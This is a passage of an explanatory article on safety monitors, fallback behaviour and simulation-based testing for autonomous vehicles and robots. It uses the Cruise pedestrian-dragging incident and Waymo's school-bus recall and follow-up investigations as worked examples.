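The first monitor is useless because it has the same error as the simulator, and it would still pass every test in that simulator. The third is safe, but it will often interrupt the policy when the policy would have braked in time, and each interruption is a hard stop that can injure a passenger or surprise the driver behind.

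### Limits that keep a machine within safe states

A gentler kind of monitor changes the policy's commands only as much as it has to. The engineer defines a quantity b that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of safety, and the monitor permits only commands that satisfy

rate of change of b ≥ −α b

where α is a constant that the engineer chooses. The closer the machine is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it. Engineers call b a *control barrier function*.

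Suppose a service robot should stay at least 0.5 m from a wall. Then b is its distance d from the wall minus 0.5 m, and b falls at the robot's speed v as the robot approaches. The rule becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.5). With α = 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 1.5 m/s when it is 2 m away, 0.5 m/s at 1 m, and 0.1 m/s at 0.6 m. It slows smoothly and never has to make an emergency stop.

This works only if the measured distance is accurate and the robot can slow down as fast as the rule requires. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 40 cm, the robot will come within 10 cm of the wall. If the wall is glass and the sensor doesn't detect it, the rule doesn't slow the robot at all.

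### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors check whether the policy's inputs resemble its training data. One method trains a second network to compress and reconstruct ordinary camera images, then flags an image as unfamiliar if the network reconstructs it badly. Another measures how much the policy's outputs vary when some of its connections are randomly switched off, as Stocco and colleagues did in their 2021 model-car experiments.

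Both methods give a score, and the developer has to choose the threshold at which the machine reacts. At the threshold Stocco and colleagues chose, the score missed 4 of the 25 cases in which the car passed in simulation but failed in reality (16%), and falsely flagged 21 of the 61 cases in which the real car did well (34%). A car that stopped for no reason in a third of its good runs would be unusable. The researchers didn't use the score to stop a moving car, though, so a live monitor could do better or worse.

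Even a much better monitor produces mostly false triggers if danger is rare. Suppose one trip in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 95% of dangerous trips but also triggers on 1% of safe ones. In a million trips, it catches 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and produces 9,999 false triggers. About 99% of its triggers are therefore false, and remote staff who deal with them all day may start to dismiss the real ones.

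### When the monitor shares the error

Multiplying the error rates of a policy and its monitor gives their combined error rate only if their errors are independent. If the driving software misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor independently misses one in 100, both will miss the same person about once in 100,000 encounters. But if both use the same camera, and low sun blinds it in one encounter in 10,000, both will also miss the pedestrian in those cases, which raises the combined rate to about 11 in 100,000.

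Running the monitor on a separate computer doesn't help much if it uses the same model and the same sensor data. It needs a different source of information, such as radar alongside a camera, or a switch on the landing gear like the ones Amazon removed from its drones. The values it uses for delay and grip should come from measurements of the real machine. Testing it with deliberately wrong sensor readings is also useful, because a simulator in which the sensors always agree can't reveal a shared fault.

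### What each machine can fall back on

A monitor that detects danger still needs something safe to do. The choices differ greatly between machines.

| Machine | Usual fallback | What it needs | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Stop in the lane, or pull over | Brakes and, for pulling over, a correct view of the surroundings | Another vehicle hits it, it blocks an ambulance, or it drives over someone |
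| Multirotor drone | Hover, return or land | Working motors, enough charge, correct height | It lands on someone, or drifts into an obstacle |
| Wheeled service robot | Stop | Brakes | It keeps a person trapped, or blocks a corridor |
| Walking robot | Crouch or lie down slowly | Working motors and balance | It falls on someone |

The drone's fallback takes the longest. A descent from 60 m at 3 m/s lasts 20 seconds, and a drone that drifts at 1 m/s because its position estimate is wrong will land 20 m from where it should. The developer has to reserve battery charge for the descent and make sure there are suitable landing places along the route. A robot that has pinned someone against a wall should back away instead of stopping, so its fallback has to distinguish this situation from those in which stopping is safer.

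The worst known example of a harmful fallback involved a robotaxi from Cruise, then owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, according to FreightWaves, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The car's sensor system didn't detect her underneath. The car then followed its post-collision routine of pulling over, dragging her 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7 mph.

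The article doesn't mention simulation, so we can't conclude from this case that a simulator was at fault. But many simulated tests end at the moment of impact, so they never run the fallback routine. The routine also relied on the same perception system that had lost track of the pedestrian. A car that stays where it is after hitting someone may block the road, but that is usually less harmful than moving.

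### Waymo and the school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. US law generally requires drivers to stop while a bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm. Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a feature that kept the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

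The feature was old and had not caused this behaviour before, which is a good reason to repeat all the tests after an update, including those for unchanged parts. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first event that it later attributed to the fault happened on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and it installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 driving systems, and no collisions had occurred.

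Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter the Texas school district sent to Waymo on 20 November, counts 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place.

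Those five are weaker evidence against the fix than they appear, because some of the cars may not have received it yet. The recall report also attributes only 12 citations to the fault, which leaves out at least seven of the district's 19 cases. Some may have had other causes that the fix was not meant to address.

The Austin school district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had a better fix for their illegal passing of school buses. In an e-mail, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025). Waymo had refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient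 and its cars better than human drivers in these situations. In the 2026 recall over freeway construction zones, by contrast, Waymo changed the scope of its cars' operation while it developed a remedy (NHTSA, 2026).

The clearest failure after the fix came on 12 January 2026. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed that bus.

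This failure differed from the one in the recall report. The car had stopped, and the error came from the remote staff who were meant to catch its mistakes. One wrong answer isn't enough to estimate their error rate without knowing how many such questions they answer. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

### What tests the fix had passed

The public record contains almost no detail about how Waymo tested the fix. In its recall report, Waymo wrote that it deployed the fix after "successful validation", without saying whether that meant simulation, track tests or supervised driving, how many cases it included or what counted as a pass. On 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo for all tests and simulations related to the illegal passes, with their criteria and results (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Without Waymo's answers, outsiders can't tell whether a simulator gave false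 confidence in the fix or whether Waymo tested the wrong situations.

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, in School Transportation News, describes a later test. In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed.

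A test like that could easily miss the fault. Suppose each car met a bus every two minutes, for 240 encounters in all, and a car wrongly drove on in one encounter in 1,000. The chance of seeing at least one failure would be 21%. It would be lower if no traffic in the car park could make a car conclude it was blocking someone, or if no car needed to ask a remote worker for help.

It's also hard to tell how much the November fix achieved. The district's count rose from 20 on 1 December (quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*, 2025) to 24 by mid-January. If two of those six weeks were school holidays, the old rate would have produced about six new cases on average, with a more than one-in-four chance of four or fewer.

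Later evidence is more favourable to Waymo. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had counted happened after the fix. But Waymo told reporters it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). At the old rate, Austin alone would have issued about 30 citations in the roughly 20 school weeks since then. If Waymo's claim is right, and the cars still meet as many buses, their behaviour has almost certainly improved. The November fix can't be the only cause, because Waymo's safety chief told a Senate hearing in February that the company had made many changes and was collecting data on the buses' lighting patterns, as CBS News reported.

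### Rebuilding an incident in simulation

A developer can recreate an incident like these in a simulator to find its cause and test a fix. The school-bus case shows what the simulation has to include.

1. Save the sensor recordings, the commands, the map, the exact software version and any messages to and from remote staff.
2. Recreate the scene: the bus, its lights, the moment when the stop arm came out, and the movements of everyone nearby.
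3. Run the original software from a point several seconds before the mistake, and check that it makes the same mistake.
4. Replace it with the repaired software and run the scene again.
5. Vary the scene and repeat.

The fourth step is informative only if developers have done the third, which they may be tempted to skip. If the original software also waits correctly in the rebuilt scene, the scene is missing whatever caused the failure, and the repaired version would have passed even if the repair did nothing.

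The developer checks the rebuild against the log by comparing the car's position and speed over time. Suppose the real car waited 4.0 s before driving off. If ten simulated runs of the original software wait between 3.8 and 4.3 s, the difference from the log is no larger than the simulator's own variation between runs. If they wait 9 s, the rebuild has left out something that affected how long the real car waited.

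The developer should compare what the software detected, predicted and planned at each moment, as well as the car's path, because the simulated car could drive off for a different reason than the real one. For example, the simulated car might fail to notice the flashing lights, while the real car noticed them but decided that it was blocking the bus. A repair for the real car's fault would then appear not to work in simulation. NHTSA asked Waymo for this kind of record: video from at least 30 seconds before each potential violation until 30 seconds after it, alongside renderings of the car's planned paths, its predictions for other road users, and its speed.

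The repaired run is less certain than the original, because the log doesn't record what would have happened next. Once the car stays put, a driver behind it might honk, overtake or hit it. The simulator has to generate that behaviour, and the developer should try several versions.

Passing the rebuilt incident shows that the software now handles that scene. Passing twelve such rebuilds, one for each citation in the recall report, would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 22% in similar encounters. That figure assumes a random sample, but engineers use known incidents to design the repair, so the repaired software is expected to do well on them. A rebuild of the September event would not have predicted the January event unless somebody had added a remote worker who gives the wrong answer.

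A developer can get stronger evidence that a fix works by hiding some incidents from the engineers who write it, then using those incidents as a final test. Varying the make of bus, the lighting, the number of lanes and the remote worker's answer tests whether the fix works beyond the original scene. After release, the useful measure is the number of illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses, since citations also fall when schools close or the cars move elsewhere. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each of its cars had encountered, a figure needed to calculate this rate.
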